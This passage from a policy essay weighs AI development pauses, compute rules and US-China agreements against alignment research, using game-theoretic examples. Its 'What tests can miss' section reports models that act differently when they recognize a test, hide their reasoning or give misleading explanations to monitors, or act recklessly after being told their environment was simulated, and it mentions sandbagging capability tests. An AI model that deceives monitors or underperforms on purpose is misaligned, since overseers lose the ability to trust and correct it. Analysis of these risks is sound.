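- Senior leaders from research and safety, including the chief scientist, review the case, and any one of them can veto the run.
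- Training pauses automatically if nobody responds to a high-priority safety alert in time.
- If someone finds a new problem that might invalidate the safety case, the company prepares to pause every affected run.

The automatic pause and the individual veto are the strongest parts of the guidelines, since most company procedures let a run continue unless someone decides to stop it. Here a run also stops if people fail to act, and one worried executive can overrule several eager ones. But everyone with a veto works for OpenAI. The guidelines give internal oversight bodies access to the safety case, but they do not give an outsider the role that Carlsmith gives a regulator. OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into practice when it published them.

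By November the procedure had spread beyond RL. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use inside the company, and another before release. OpenAI says these requirements slow its releases. It now trains frontier models without live internet access, and uses its strongest models to look for ways out of its containment. Anthropic's pretraining delay is conditional too, since its length depends on progress by January.

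Doubts remain inside the companies despite these steps. In late November, Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules* reported, citing Axios, that employees at Anthropic and OpenAI doubted whether their most advanced internal models could ever be safe to release, and that some questioned whether to train stronger models before better safety methods exist.

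### What tests can miss

A conditional promise works only if the test detects the danger. Tests of dangerous abilities give a lower bound on what a model can do. A model that breaks into a secured system during a test has that ability, but one that fails may only have lacked the right tools, instructions or extra training. In the example of ten training runs, a test that misses one of the two dangerous models leaves the risk at 12 percent instead of 4, and the developer may believe that model is safe.

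Alignment tests have a similar weakness, because good behavior in a few hundred trials is weak evidence against rare failures. If a model resists temptation in all 300 trials, the result is still consistent, at 95 percent confidence, with misbehavior in up to 1 percent of cases, or 10,000 times in a million such tasks. More trials help only if they resemble real use, and tests have a poor record on this. After the July incidents, Anthropic concluded that its pre-release audits had not revealed misalignment this severe. It has added tests for the behavior it missed, but still finds it hard to identify the most worrying behavior in advance.

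A model may also behave differently because it recognizes a test, and one that behaves well only when it thinks people are watching can pass every test. OpenAI's guidelines call for tracking whether models recognize tests and change their behavior, according to 卜. The Anthropic incidents show the opposite mistake. The models had been told that their environment was simulated, and they may have explained away evidence that they were on the real internet. A model that behaves recklessly when it thinks nothing is real can do harm if it is wrong.

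Developers partly rely on reading a model's written reasoning to catch this. Sources in the Axios report say that some advanced internal models have shown signs of hiding their reasoning or giving misleading explanations that satisfy human monitors. If so, the tests could become less reliable at the capability levels where restraint matters most. Better alignment research can also help with this problem, for instance by inspecting a model's internal activity instead of its explanations. Until it does, a safety case should probably count passed tests as weaker evidence for continuing than failed tests are for stopping.

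An evaluation that wrongly passes an unsafe model can lead to the lifting of restraint that would otherwise have stayed in place, making restraint worse aimed. Companies might also use a run of good results to argue that nobody needs restraint at all, which could weaken political support for it.

### Promises that depend on rivals

Even a reliable test restrains a company only to the extent that the company's policy requires it to act on the result. In an earlier version of its scaling policy, Anthropic pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The version that took effect in February 2026 dropped that pledge. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026) reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

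The change is defensible, since a company that stops alone may leave the frontier to less careful rivals, and a promise the company would abandon under pressure was never very believable. But the change also weakens the link between evidence and action. A bad test result used to be enough, in principle, to trigger a pause. Now the same result might lead to a pause if Anthropic is well ahead but not if it is level with its rivals, and companies are most tempted to cut corners in close races.

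Anthropic paused some training in August under the new policy, and OpenAI stopped work even though this put it at some competitive disadvantage. But all these stops were partial, and the ones with known end dates lasted weeks. They are evidence that companies will stop for a while to fix a specific fault. Nobody has yet seen whether a company whose safety case had failed would accept a year's delay while a rival kept going.

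OpenAI has since proposed shared rules to deal with this. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), developers would have to show adequate safeguards at each agreed capability threshold before going further. The first check would test how well people can monitor the model, though OpenAI has not set the threshold or specified how a developer would pass. If rivals adopted the same rules and applied them consistently, a company would no longer fall behind them because it failed a test.

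## Does safety research make agreements to slow down easier to keep?

National law can hold rival companies to the same rules, but no authority can do the same for the United States and China. An agreement between them to slow down lasts only as long as each government prefers keeping it to breaking it. Safety research affects that preference by changing how dangerous each choice is.

Many people describe an AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Both then race, although both would prefer that neither did. Carlsmith argues that the race may instead be a stag hunt. In a stag hunt, holding back is the best reply to a rival who holds back, and racing is the best reply to a rival who races. He illustrates this with invented chances of human extinction:

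- 50 percent if your country builds superintelligence first, and otherwise your country leads the world.
- 60 percent if the rival builds it first, and otherwise the rival leads the world.
- 10 percent if neither rushes, with a world order somewhere between those two.

If the rival is going to rush, it is better to rush too, since being first brings a lower risk and a better outcome. If the rival holds back, rushing adds 40 percentage points to the risk of extinction, and leading the world may not be worth that.

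### What makes holding back the best reply

Whether this works depends on how much each government minds being led by the other. Suppose a world your country leads is worth 1, extinction is worth 0, and the shared order is worth the average of a world you lead and a world the rival leads. Rushing alone is then worth 0.5, and holding back together is worth 0.9 times the value of the shared order. Holding back is better if a world the rival leads is worth more than about 0.11. A government that thinks its rival's rule is hardly better than extinction would rush anyway, and the game would still be a prisoner's dilemma.

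The result also depends on the risks, as the table shows.

| Risk if you rush alone | Risk if neither rushes | Holding back is the best reply if a rival-led world is worth more than |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 0.11 |
| 50% | 30% | 0.43 |
| 50% | 45% | 0.82 |
| 20% | 10% | 0.78 |

In the third row, going slowly brings little safety, so only a government that hardly cares who leads would hold back. Alignment research done during the delay moves a pair of countries from the third row toward the first. The last row shows that if alignment becomes good enough to make even a rushed project fairly safe, more governments will be tempted to rush, which undermines an agreement. Safety research therefore supports an agreement when it mostly makes the slow path safer, rather than the fast one.

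A stag hunt also requires trust. Suppose a rival-led world is worth 0.5, and two countries that both rush are equally likely to finish first. With Carlsmith's risk figures, a country should hold back if it is at least 46 percent sure that its rival will too. If the slow path carried a 30 percent risk, the country would need to be at least 86 percent sure. Carlsmith warns that a government which assumes its rival will defect can cause that defection.

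He also notes that a government that doesn't believe in the danger will race regardless and won't want an agreement. But some of the beliefs that motivate racing should also make a government more cautious. Katzke and Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) that if superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, racing for it raises the risk of a war between great powers and of losing control. If these dangers raised the risk of rushing alone from 50 to 60 percent, holding back would be the best reply even for a government that put no value on a rival-led world.

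### How long a country has to respond

Countries can trust each other more easily when each can detect cheating in time to respond. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, extends his hazard model to two countries and asks how long they could keep an agreement to pause. He assumes a prisoner's dilemma, so each government would cheat if nobody were watching.

In his scenario, the follower is six months behind the leader. At the start, about 81 percent of its progress comes from copying the leader's methods, and the rest comes from its own research. If the leader stops, the follower has less to copy as it gets closer, so it needs about 12 months to catch up instead of six. The leader can therefore pause alone for up to 12 months without losing its lead. If it spends the pause on safety research, the chance of a catastrophe caused by either country falls from 80 percent to 29 percent.

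If both countries pause for 12 months, the risk is 27 percent, hardly better. The agreement is valuable because it can last longer, and a joint pause of 24 months lowers the risk to 7 percent. However, this assumes that the first country to finish the takeoff also ends the danger from the other, for instance by using its AI systems for defense. If the other country instead continues its own, less safe development, the risk after the 24-month pause is 79 percent.

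The agreement gets harder to keep because compute keeps growing during the pause. Both countries' best models stay at the same level, but a secret project that starts later has more chips and catches up sooner. A country that takes ten months to discover cheating would catch it in time at the start of the pause but too late a year into it.

Gan then gives each outcome a value for each country. Survival is worth 1, and full control of the world's strategic future is worth another 4, of which each country expects half under an agreement or in an open race. The chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if both pause, 20 percent if one advances and 40 percent if both do. After subtracting costs, the outcomes are worth the following:

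- 3.2 for secretly advancing without an answer from the rival
- 2.5 for keeping the agreement
- 1.0 for racing openly
- 0.6 for waiting while the rival advances

A cheater who is caught in time gets 1.0, because the other country resumes development and the race is on. Cheating therefore risks 1.5 (the difference between 2.5 and 1.0) for a chance to gain 0.7. It stops being attractive once the chance of getting caught in time is at least 32 percent. If inspectors make m discoveries a month on average, and the other country has w months in which a discovery would still help, this requires

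m × w ≥ 0.383.

Halving the time to respond doubles the monitoring needed. Gan sets each country's monitoring cost at 27 × m, and neither country will accept a cost above the 1.5 it gains from cooperating.

| Month of the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up | Cost of enough monitoring | Is it worth paying? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | Yes |
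| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | No |

The cost reaches 1.5 at month 18.9, when the follower could catch up in 6.89 months. After that, voluntary cooperation fails in this example, even though the visible gap between the two countries has not changed.

This deterrence is weak, since a country that cheated would still succeed 68 percent of the time. Catching 90 percent of attempts would cost about 5.2 even at the start, more than three times what either country gains from the agreement.

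### What matched safety research adds

An agreement can require both countries to do safety research as well as to pause. In Gan's strongest version, the follower does as much safety research as the leader while both comply, and inspectors verify this. He assumes that without the agreement, the follower would learn about safety only half as fast. Matching the leader's research lowers the risk after a 36-month joint pause from 2.3 percent to 1.6 percent.

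He applies the same proportional cut to the 10 percent risk in the game, which raises the value of keeping the agreement from 2.5 to 2.6. Each country is then willing to pay slightly more for monitoring. Each also needs slightly less of it, because cheating now gains only 0.6 more than cooperating. The follower's catch-up time can fall to 5.44 months before cooperation fails, and the agreement lasts until month 25.5.

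| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation is worthwhile |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Matched safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never worthwhile |
| Two months needed to restart development | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
| Follower has as much compute as the leader and copies nothing | Never worthwhile |

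The figure of 31.8 months comes from cheaper monitoring alone, without matched research. The example stops applying at that point because too little of the planned 36-month pause remains for a secret project to catch up before the leader restarts.

Requiring matched research means inspectors have to check the safety programs too, and the benefit disappears if this raises the cost of monitoring by more than 27 percent. AI labor might make monitoring cheaper, but Carlsmith points out that any AI systems used for this would have to be safe themselves. Alignment research could therefore also help by giving both governments AI inspectors they can rely on.

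The weakest assumption here is that safety research protects only countries that keep the agreement. A government that breaks out would still have what it learned. If the same research cut the risk by 32 percent in every case, including a secret advance and an open race, Gan's formulas would give the opposite result, because racing would be less risky and cheating more attractive. The leader would need 12.6 months to respond to a secret advance but has only 12 even at the start, so the agreement would never be worthwhile. Even if research removed the same 3.2 percentage points of risk in each case, the agreement would end before month 18.

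Safety research probably gives countries some reason to keep an agreement to slow down. Much of the benefit of a pause comes from having time to apply what researchers learn to the next model, and a country that breaks the agreement gives up that time. Negotiators could strengthen this incentive by making other benefits conditional on compliance, such as access to shared test facilities or joint research teams, though they can't withhold published results.

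### Payoffs that nobody has measured

Gan says that he had no evidence to guide the values he gave to survival and control, and that his dates aren't estimates of how long a treaty would last. The direction of his result is more believable than the specific month. In his example, a country advancing alone faces only a 20 percent risk. If that risk were above 34 percent, cheating would be worth less than cooperating, and the example would become a stag hunt with little need for inspectors. But if the follower expected to get only 40 percent of control in an open race, it would be more tempted to cheat, and the agreement would last only until month 2.9.

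He also runs the game with risks taken from his own takeoff scenario, where a race carries an 80 percent chance of catastrophe and the 36-month pause 2.3 percent. An agreement then can't start right away, because resuming the race would be so dangerous that the leader would rather keep waiting even if it found the follower cheating. The follower knows this, so the threat to resume the race doesn't deter it. Safety research during the first months of the pause makes a race less dangerous, and from month 6.1 the threat is believable. The agreement is worthwhile from then until month 10.4. If a full-speed takeoff carries a 25 percent risk instead of 75 percent, the threat is believable immediately, but the countries gain so little from cooperating that the agreement lasts only until month 0.1.

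In the model, safety research that makes a race more survivable harms an agreement to slow down in one setting and is necessary to it in another, so it is hard to draw a general rule. The model's most reliable lesson is probably that the leader's response must be one it would actually carry out.

Racing also remains an equilibrium throughout, because each country does best to race if it expects the other to, even when an agreement would make both better off. The model shows when cooperation could hold, but not that governments would choose it.

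### Approving the next step without giving away secrets

A pause that ends in approval of the next step creates a further difficulty, because someone has to review the safety case. Within one country, a company can show its safety case to a regulator that keeps its secrets. Carlsmith thinks this is much harder between rival countries. An international body would probably employ people from both, and the United States would expect anything it showed them to reach Beijing. If China were running a secret project, the leaked methods would speed it up and shorten the pause for everyone. China would have the same worry about showing its safety case to American inspectors.

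Gan's example counts the money and effort spent on monitoring but leaves out the harm to a country's security from being transparent enough to prove that it complies. He notes that the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman use this harm to explain why arms control is rare. Leaks would also let the follower catch up sooner, since in Gan's scenario its catch-up time depends on how fast it picks up the leader's methods. Halving that rate extends the time from 12 months to 14.9.

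Carlsmith sees several ways out, each with a drawback. The countries could share everything, but the leader would have to give up its advantage. They could stop without a procedure for approving further steps, but then they would have no agreed way to use their safety progress. One country or coalition could impose restraint on the rest while keeping its own secrets, but this would concentrate power. He also hopes that AI-assisted verification or a more neutral evaluator might let countries avoid the choice.

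Sharing safety research should be easier than sharing safety cases. Some safety research still reveals how a company trains its models, but Carlsmith notes that countries wouldn't have to share all of it if each could show separately that its next step was safe. Research on how to demonstrate a model's safety without revealing how it was made would therefore be especially useful to an agreement. Alignment researchers at a single company have little reason to prioritize this work, since they can already see the training methods.

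### Algorithms keep improving

A pause that limits compute doesn't stop people from finding ways to do more with less. A project with a tenth of the leader's compute reaches a frozen frontier once better algorithms have made up the factor of ten. If algorithms become g times as efficient each year, this takes

12 × ln(10) / ln(g) months.

| Share of the leader's compute | Algorithms improve 3 times a year | Algorithms improve 6 times a year |
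|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25 months | 15 months |
| 1% | 50 months | 31 months |

Carlsmith uses an estimate by Ho and colleagues that works out to about 2.8 times a year, with a range that extends to about 5.3 times. Three times a year is therefore close to their central estimate, and six times is a stress test slightly beyond their range, in case AI systems speed up the research.

These times assume that the hidden project's compute stays fixed. If that compute also doubled every six months, as in Gan's scenario, a project starting with a tenth of the leader's compute would catch up in about 11 months at the slower rate of improvement and 9 months at the faster rate. At the slower rate, inspectors who kept hidden compute from growing would more than double the length of the pause.

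Faster alignment research can make up for some of the lost time. At the 4.8-fold speed-up from the earlier example, even 15 months would allow as much work as about six years at today's pace. But the same AI labor could also make algorithms improve faster.

Verifying that nobody is working on algorithms is much harder than counting chips. Carlsmith compares the problem to the Biological Weapons Convention, which lacked effective verification and didn't stop the Soviet Union from running a huge secret weapons program. He thinks that if governments can't verify restraint on algorithms, each may secretly continue the research because it assumes the others will. Surveillance thorough enough to rule this out would itself be frightening. A less intrusive option is to tighten the limits on compute as algorithms improve.

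*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposes restricting dangerous research as well as the scale of training. A ban on such research would slow AI progress if it worked, but it requires a kind of verification that Carlsmith doubts is possible.

### Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, which Thomas Larsen, Daniel Kokotajlo and four colleagues published in July 2026, takes nearly the opposite approach to secrets. It presents "Plan A" as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the plan, American and Chinese action delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the plan slows research, forces AI companies to be more transparent and spreads power across more companies and countries.

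In Gan's summary of the scenario, the two governments agree in 2029 not to race. They let AI advance under joint rules to the level of top human experts, pause there in 2035 and restart in 2040. During the pause, each side declares its compute, inspectors count chips and audit data centers, and training takes place only in audited clusters.

The AI 2040 plan combines restraint with safety research through a rule called "Total Research Transparency". *A short summary of AI 2040* describes an initial halt to all new training runs, followed by a restart in which frontier companies must publish their algorithms. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes the delay as "a cautious decade spent solving alignment". Public algorithms would let every country copy the safety methods its rivals use in training. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice*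 adds that regulators and outside researchers could look for dangerous approaches before anyone scales them up, so that work on them could stop.

Publishing everything removes the secrecy problem in joint approval, because there is nothing left to leak. It also makes rivals more alike, which shortens cooperation in Gan's model. If the two countries have equal compute and equally capable models, and a 12-month lead would be decisive, cooperation lasts until month 12.4 instead of 18.9. Plan A's pause is meant to last 60 months. Gan doesn't conclude that the pause would fail, since cheaper monitoring and verified safety research could extend the agreement, but his dates suggest it would need far better terms than those in his example.

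A secret project using chips that escape the audits could also undermine the agreement. By the figures above, a project with 1 percent of the compute behind the frozen frontier would reach that frontier in 31 to 50 months, less time than the pause would last. It would still have to go well beyond the frontier to build superintelligence, but public algorithms would spare it much of the research.

A commenter on *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* thinks sudden breakthroughs that work with far less than frontier compute are rare. If so, one is unlikely during a short pause but more likely over five years. *A short summary of AI 2040* acknowledges that a longer pause raises the risk of a secret defector.

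The AI Futures Project itself calls Plan A "the least bad plan we currently know of" and considers it plausible enough to aim for.

### Leaving the race and publishing anyway

Even without an agreement, an actor that slows down alone can publish its safety research, as Carlsmith notes. Gan's scenario gives an idea of how much this helps if both countries complete the takeoff and the first to finish doesn't protect the other.

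| | Follower uses only its own safety research | Follower also adopts half of the leader's safety progress |
|---|---|---|
| Leader races | 99% | 94% |
| Leader slows down and puts 25 percent of its compute into safety | 90% | 35% |

Each entry is the chance that either country causes a catastrophe. Sharing safety research lowers that chance by 5 percentage points if the leader races and by 55 if the leader slows down, so restraint and alignment progress are strong complements here. The difference arises partly because a risk near 99 percent barely falls until most of the hazard is gone. Measured as cumulative hazard, the reduction from sharing is roughly the same in both rows.

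The leader in this example slows down but stays ahead, so its results keep coming from models at least as capable as the follower's. An actor that drops out completely would learn from models that fall further behind every month, and its findings might not apply to the most dangerous systems. The follower also has to adopt the methods, which is more likely if they cost little and don't make its models less useful. Such methods would make the race safer but also give the follower less reason to agree to stop.

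## Do restraint and alignment compete for AI labor and compute?

Discovering an alignment method can take a lot of labor and compute even if adopting it takes little. AI systems would do much of this research, and if the amount of AI labor is fixed, any labor that goes to restraint work, such as verifying an agreement, forecasting capabilities or drafting a policy, is unavailable for alignment.

Restraint and alignment do compete for AI labor and compute, but that doesn't make them substitutes. An airline pays for planes and pilots out of one budget, so spending more on planes leaves less for pilots. Another plane is still worth more to an airline that has pilots to fly it.

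The small model from earlier, with risk starting at 75 percent, gives a numerical example of this. Suppose that people working without AI would achieve a safety productivity of 0.02 and six months of delay. Suppose also that each unit of AI labor adds either 0.01 to safety productivity, if used for alignment, or two months of delay, if used for restraint.

| Units spent on alignment | Units spent on restraint | Safety productivity | Months of delay | Risk |
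|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.02 | 6 | 71% |
| 5 | 0 | 0.07 | 6 | 60% |
| 0 | 5 | 0.02 | 16 | 63% |
| 10 | 0 | 0.12 | 6 | 49% |
| 0 | 10 | 0.02 | 26 | 56% |
| 5 | 5 | 0.07 | 16 | 36% |

Five units of restraint labor remove 7 points of risk alone, but 23 points when another five units go to alignment, so the two are complements. They also compete, because someone with only ten units has to choose among the last three rows. An even split is much better than putting all ten units into either one.

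The best split depends on how much delay AI labor can produce. If each unit of restraint labor added half a month or less, all ten units would be best used on alignment. Delay and alignment research would still be complements, because better research would make delay more valuable. In this model, moving labor to restraint is worthwhile when it lengthens the delay by a larger proportion than it reduces safety productivity.

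### The 2022 debate about buying time

In late 2022, people working on AI safety debated on online forums how to divide their labor. One proposal estimated that about 80 percent of alignment researchers were trying to solve alignment directly. It suggested that only half should, and that the other half should work on buying time, mostly through outreach to AI developers and research that might persuade them to slow down.

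The case for switching from alignment research to work on delay was that a year's delay gives every alignment researcher another year. If 300 people do equally useful research, each contributes a third of a percent of the total. Someone who switches breaks even by extending the remaining time by a third of a percent, which is about six days if advanced AI is five years away. The more alignment researchers there are, the shorter the delay needed to break even.

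One critic replied that perhaps 30,000 people were advancing capabilities, a hundred times as many as were working on alignment, so slowing them down would be very hard. A defender answered that those people make both restraint and alignment less likely to succeed, so their number doesn't favor either one. This is only partly right because, as another participant pointed out, AI companies would gladly adopt a cheap safety technique, whereas a delay threatens the work and income of everyone in the field.

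Other critics expected inexperienced people to do damage in strategy and politics, and feared that seeking influence would tempt them to exaggerate. These are reasons to be careful about who switches, but they don't refute the arithmetic.

Abundant AI labor makes the break-even point easier to reach. If a company has 100,000 copies of a model working on alignment, moving 1,000 of them to restraint gives up at most 1 percent of that research, and less if returns are diminishing. Those copies would need to extend a 12-month pause by less than four days to make up for the loss. The main question is whether there is enough useful restraint work for them to do.

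### Which work can absorb AI labor?

Alignment research can absorb a lot of AI labor and compute. Chen and colleagues gave each of their ten alignment failures to five AI researchers, and a company could in principle work on a hundred failures at once. Some researchers expect safety research to gain more from extra labor than capabilities research does, because few people work on safety now and some of the work is theory that needs no experiments. But the steps that AI can't speed up eventually limit the gain.

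Some restraint work also grows with the supply of AI labor. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests using AI systems as auditors inside companies. An AI auditor can read confidential records, report whether the company is following the rules, and then have its memory wiped, so it is less likely to leak secrets than a human inspector. Automated auditors could also review all of a company's AI research for signs that the company is training models to underperform on capability tests, and they would have more to review as AI activity increased.

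Other restraint tasks need only a little labor. If two governments won't negotiate, a thousand draft treaties are hardly more useful than ten. Carlsmith sees the hard questions as whether restraint is feasible and desirable in practice, especially between countries, and the answers depend heavily on political will. He thinks political will could change dramatically as AI starts to transform the world. AI labor could then suddenly become very useful for restraint, because governments that want an agreement need inspection methods and workable terms quickly.

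Some work also serves both purposes. A test that catches a model sabotaging research helps researchers fix the model and gives a regulator a reason to stop the next training run. Counting such work as only alignment or only restraint exaggerates the conflict between them.

### Should AI labor go to buying time instead?

Some people think restraint should come first. A commenter on *Can we safely automate alignment research* argues that capabilities research may be easier to automate than alignment research, because researchers can recover from a failed attempt to make a system more capable but might not recover from failing to align a powerful one. If so, working harder on automated alignment can't remove the risk. The commenter expects the people least worried about the risk to push ahead as fast as they can, and sees laws or social norms against doing so as the only remedy.

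*We won't solve post-alignment problems by doing research* makes a related argument about the problems that would remain even if alignment were solved, some of them philosophical. It argues that AI systems will probably be worse at philosophy than at AI research, so capabilities would explode before the philosophical problems were solved. If the plan is for AI systems to solve these problems during a pause, people should lay the groundwork for that pause today. Without a pause, AI systems would have to solve everything after they greatly increase productivity but before they control the future, which would work only if the problems are much easier than they look.

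Both arguments support slowing capabilities research, but neither shows that AI labor is better at slowing it than at advancing alignment. If capabilities research is easier to automate than alignment research, alignment will fall behind in an unrestrained race, but AI labor could still make a lot of progress on alignment during a pause. *Some thoughts on automating alignment research* describes a hopeful case that combines restraint with AI labor on alignment, in which a cautious coalition keeps up with its rivals until its AI systems are very productive, then pauses dangerous capabilities research.

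What humans should do now depends on how their work combines with later AI labor. *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* notes that advocates of a pause usually admit it can't last forever, so unless they expect a very long one, they seem to assume that research will go faster later. In the additive model, AI systems add their work to what humans have already done. If humans do 100 units of alignment work and AI systems then add 900, doing 10 percent more human work raises the total by only 1 percent, so preparing for a pause may be a better use of people's time. If AI systems instead multiply the human work by ten, the same extra effort raises the total by 10 percent, and alignment research today is much more valuable.

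Nobody knows which model is more accurate. Either way, the case for putting human effort into restraint now is fairly strong, because inspections and laws take years to set up. Once AI labor is abundant, most of it should probably go to alignment, where there is more for it to do, with enough set aside to monitor compliance and catch cheating.

### Restraint frees compute

AI labor and the experiments that AI researchers design both need compute. A pause can relieve a shortage of compute by freeing the share that capability research uses. In Gan's scenario, capability research uses half of the company's compute, safety research uses 5 percent, and customers use 45 percent.

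How much this helps depends on the returns to safety compute. Gan assumes that half of the usual learning needs no dedicated compute, since a company also learns from watching its deployed models. The other half grows with the square root of the compute spent on safety. If s is the percentage of compute that goes to safety research,

learning speed = 0.5 + 0.5 × √(s/5).

The table applies his formulas to a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff, after which the company follows its original path a year late. Without a pause, the risk is 75 percent.

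| Use of compute during the pause | Share for safety research | Learning speed | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it serves customers | 0% | 0.5 | 57% |
| Safety research keeps its usual share | 5% | 1 | 40% |
| Capability-research compute moves to safety | 55% | 2.16 | 15% |
| All of it goes to safety | 100% | 2.74 | 9% |

A year of delay lowers risk by 18 points or by 66, depending on how the company uses its compute. Most of the benefit comes from moving capability-research compute to safety. Moving the compute that serves customers as well nearly doubles safety compute but speeds up learning by only 27 percent.

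These limits come from Gan's assumptions, which nobody has tested. If learning rose in proportion to compute, reallocating capability research's share of compute would make learning 11 times as fast. If no learning happened without dedicated compute, a company that paused and used its compute only to serve customers would learn nothing, and the risk would rise slightly. The short, cheap training runs in Chen and colleagues' experiment suggest that compute is not the main bottleneck for well-understood failures, though harder failures would need far more compute.

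A company can benefit without stopping capability research completely. In Gan's scenario, the speed of capability research also rises with the square root of its compute. Moving three quarters of that compute to safety would halve the speed of capability research and about double the speed of safety learning. The company would then learn nearly four times as much about safety for each step in capability, with the extra time and the extra compute each contributing a factor of about two.

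Competition with China also limits how much compute companies can move. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI* argues that American labs would lose less ground than people expect if they gave up a large share of their compute, because each step up in capability takes multiplicatively more compute. This is especially true while China is short of chips. The article estimates that Chinese labs are six or seven months behind, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they couldn't follow American labs closely. It expects limits on compute to remove a chunk of the American lead, but probably not all of it.

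Political will can provide both time and compute. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025) ranks plans by how much political will they need. His Plan A, which isn't the AI Futures Project's plan of the same name, relies on strong international cooperation and allows ten years of heavy investment in safety. In Plan B, the US government secures one to three years, and in Plan C, a leading company uses its own lead of two to nine months. In Plan D, a small team inside a company works with the limited compute it gets. As political will declines, safety researchers lose both time and resources, so in these plans they rarely have to give up one to get the other.

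### Four ways to pace a company

In July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies called on the US government to help build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination. IFP, an American think tank, reports over 1,300 signatories. The AI Futures Project responded in August with four options for pacing American companies. These options leave very different amounts of compute and AI labor for alignment.

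| Option | Example of the rule | What it leaves for alignment research |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | Companies use all their compute to serve outside customers | No compute inside the company |
| Compute floors | At least 70 percent for outside customers and 25 percent for published safety research | A guaranteed 25 percent |
| Limit on the models used for AI research | Only models that finished training at least nine months ago | No guaranteed compute, and older AI researchers unless safety work is exempt |
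| Risk cap | No more than 1 percent existential risk per company per month | Whatever the company needs to stay under the cap |

The first option is the easiest to enforce, because auditors only need to check that all the compute serves outside customers. It is also the worst for alignment, because a company would have to leave idle any compute its customers don't use. In Gan's scenario, this pause leaves the risk at 57 percent. The AI Futures Project treats it as a stopgap and would add a safety share if possible. Companies could also use the pause to prepare training data for later.

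A longer pause that relies on special chips would have a similar problem. Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible* proposes a "hardwired pause", in which factories stop making chips that can train frontier models and instead make chips that can only run approved ones. The article says this pause could last a decade or more. Existing models could still supply AI labor, but alignment researchers could no longer train new frontier models for their experiments. As a partial answer, the article suggests internationally governed "scientific preserves" that would keep some chips capable of training.

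Of the four, only compute floors reserve compute for alignment by rule. The example leaves 5 percent for capability research, a tenth of the share in Gan's scenario. Companies could also meet the safety floor by donating compute to outside nonprofits, which might help researchers who lack the compute to test their ideas.

The third option slows the feedback loop in which AI systems improve their successors, and delays when they could sabotage AI research. But it might deprive alignment of its best AI labor. The AI Futures Project would ideally exempt safety research, testing and monitoring, but would drop the exemptions if they made the rule too complicated or too easy to abuse. Another version combines the limit with a safety floor and bans AI safety research on the rest of the compute, so auditors wouldn't have to judge each project.

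A risk cap rewards companies for anything that makes their systems safer, including slower but safer training methods and expensive monitoring. It also lets a company advance when it can show that this is safe, which gives alignment researchers more time with capable AI systems. Fixed compute shares add time mostly at lower capability levels, where AI labor is less useful. However, the AI Futures Project warns that a cap on near-term risk may not encourage long-run alignment research. A company could stay under the cap by monitoring its current models closely while learning little about how to align their successors.

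### Telling safety research from capability research

A safety floor has value only if companies use it for safety. Regulators know less than companies do about what a project is for, and the AI Futures Project expects most research to mix safety and capability work.

A company could undo most of the slowdown by passing off capability research as safety research. Under Gan's square-root rule, a company that puts 5 percent of its compute into capability research instead of 50 percent progresses at about 32 percent of full speed. The AI Futures Project assumes that safety research would produce capability insights worth another 5 percent of compute, which raises the figure to about 45 percent. If the company secretly used its whole safety share for capability research, it would progress at about 77 percent of full speed.

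The proposed solution is to require companies to publish the code and results from their safety compute, rather than to judge their intentions. A company that used this compute for capability research would then bear the full expense and share the benefit with its rivals. Auditors would mostly check whether the company published the work. They would also approve exceptions, such as code that reveals a model's architecture, while making sure that any capability advance becomes public.

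Publication requirements can also hinder alignment research. A company that has to publish everything may keep its best models and training methods out of its safety experiments, so the results may not apply to the systems that matter most. The AI Futures Project suggests starting with a floor of about 5 percent, low enough to do little harm even if companies spent it all on capabilities. Regulators would adjust the rules until they produced safety progress without too much capability progress, then raise the floor to around 25 percent. Alternatively, companies could keep the work private while auditors check that it is safety research and estimate how much it would improve the companies' frontier models.

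All of these rules require reliable figures on how companies use their compute. In November 2026, the AI Futures Project proposed verified disclosure of those figures as a first step and published a more concrete plan for pacing AI by reallocating compute. Companies are harder to hold to voluntary promises. In July 2023, OpenAI committed at least 20 percent of the compute it had secured to AI safety, but a year later it denied promising that compute to its Superalignment team, which was supposed to build the automated alignment researcher. Verified figures would at least have shown how much compute each kind of safety work received.

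## Do restraint and alignment compete for political support?

Lawmakers would have to pass laws to require verified compute figures and safety floors. Advocates ask them both for money, tests and audits that make AI systems safer and for limits on how fast companies build more powerful ones. Demanding limits could use up the goodwill needed to pass the milder measures. Good news about alignment could also make people less willing to accept limits.

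### Does asking for a pause cost milder measures?

Lawmakers have little time for AI, and few will take a political risk over it. If advocates use that time to push for a pause and fail, they may lose an audit law that would have passed. Carlsmith notes that badly executed restraint can do harm, for example by causing backlash and polarization without improving safety.

Something like this competition happened in 2023. According to *Measuring the Machine* (2026), safety advocates circulated letters calling for a pause in AI research, some of them comparing AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and thousands of researchers signed. AI ethics researchers, who study harms from existing systems, might have been allies, but many were outraged. Some pointed out that leading signatories ran AI companies and could have paused on their own. Joanna Bryson called one of the letters "openly regulatory interference",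 and nearly all the critics complained that the letters neglected problems AI was already causing.

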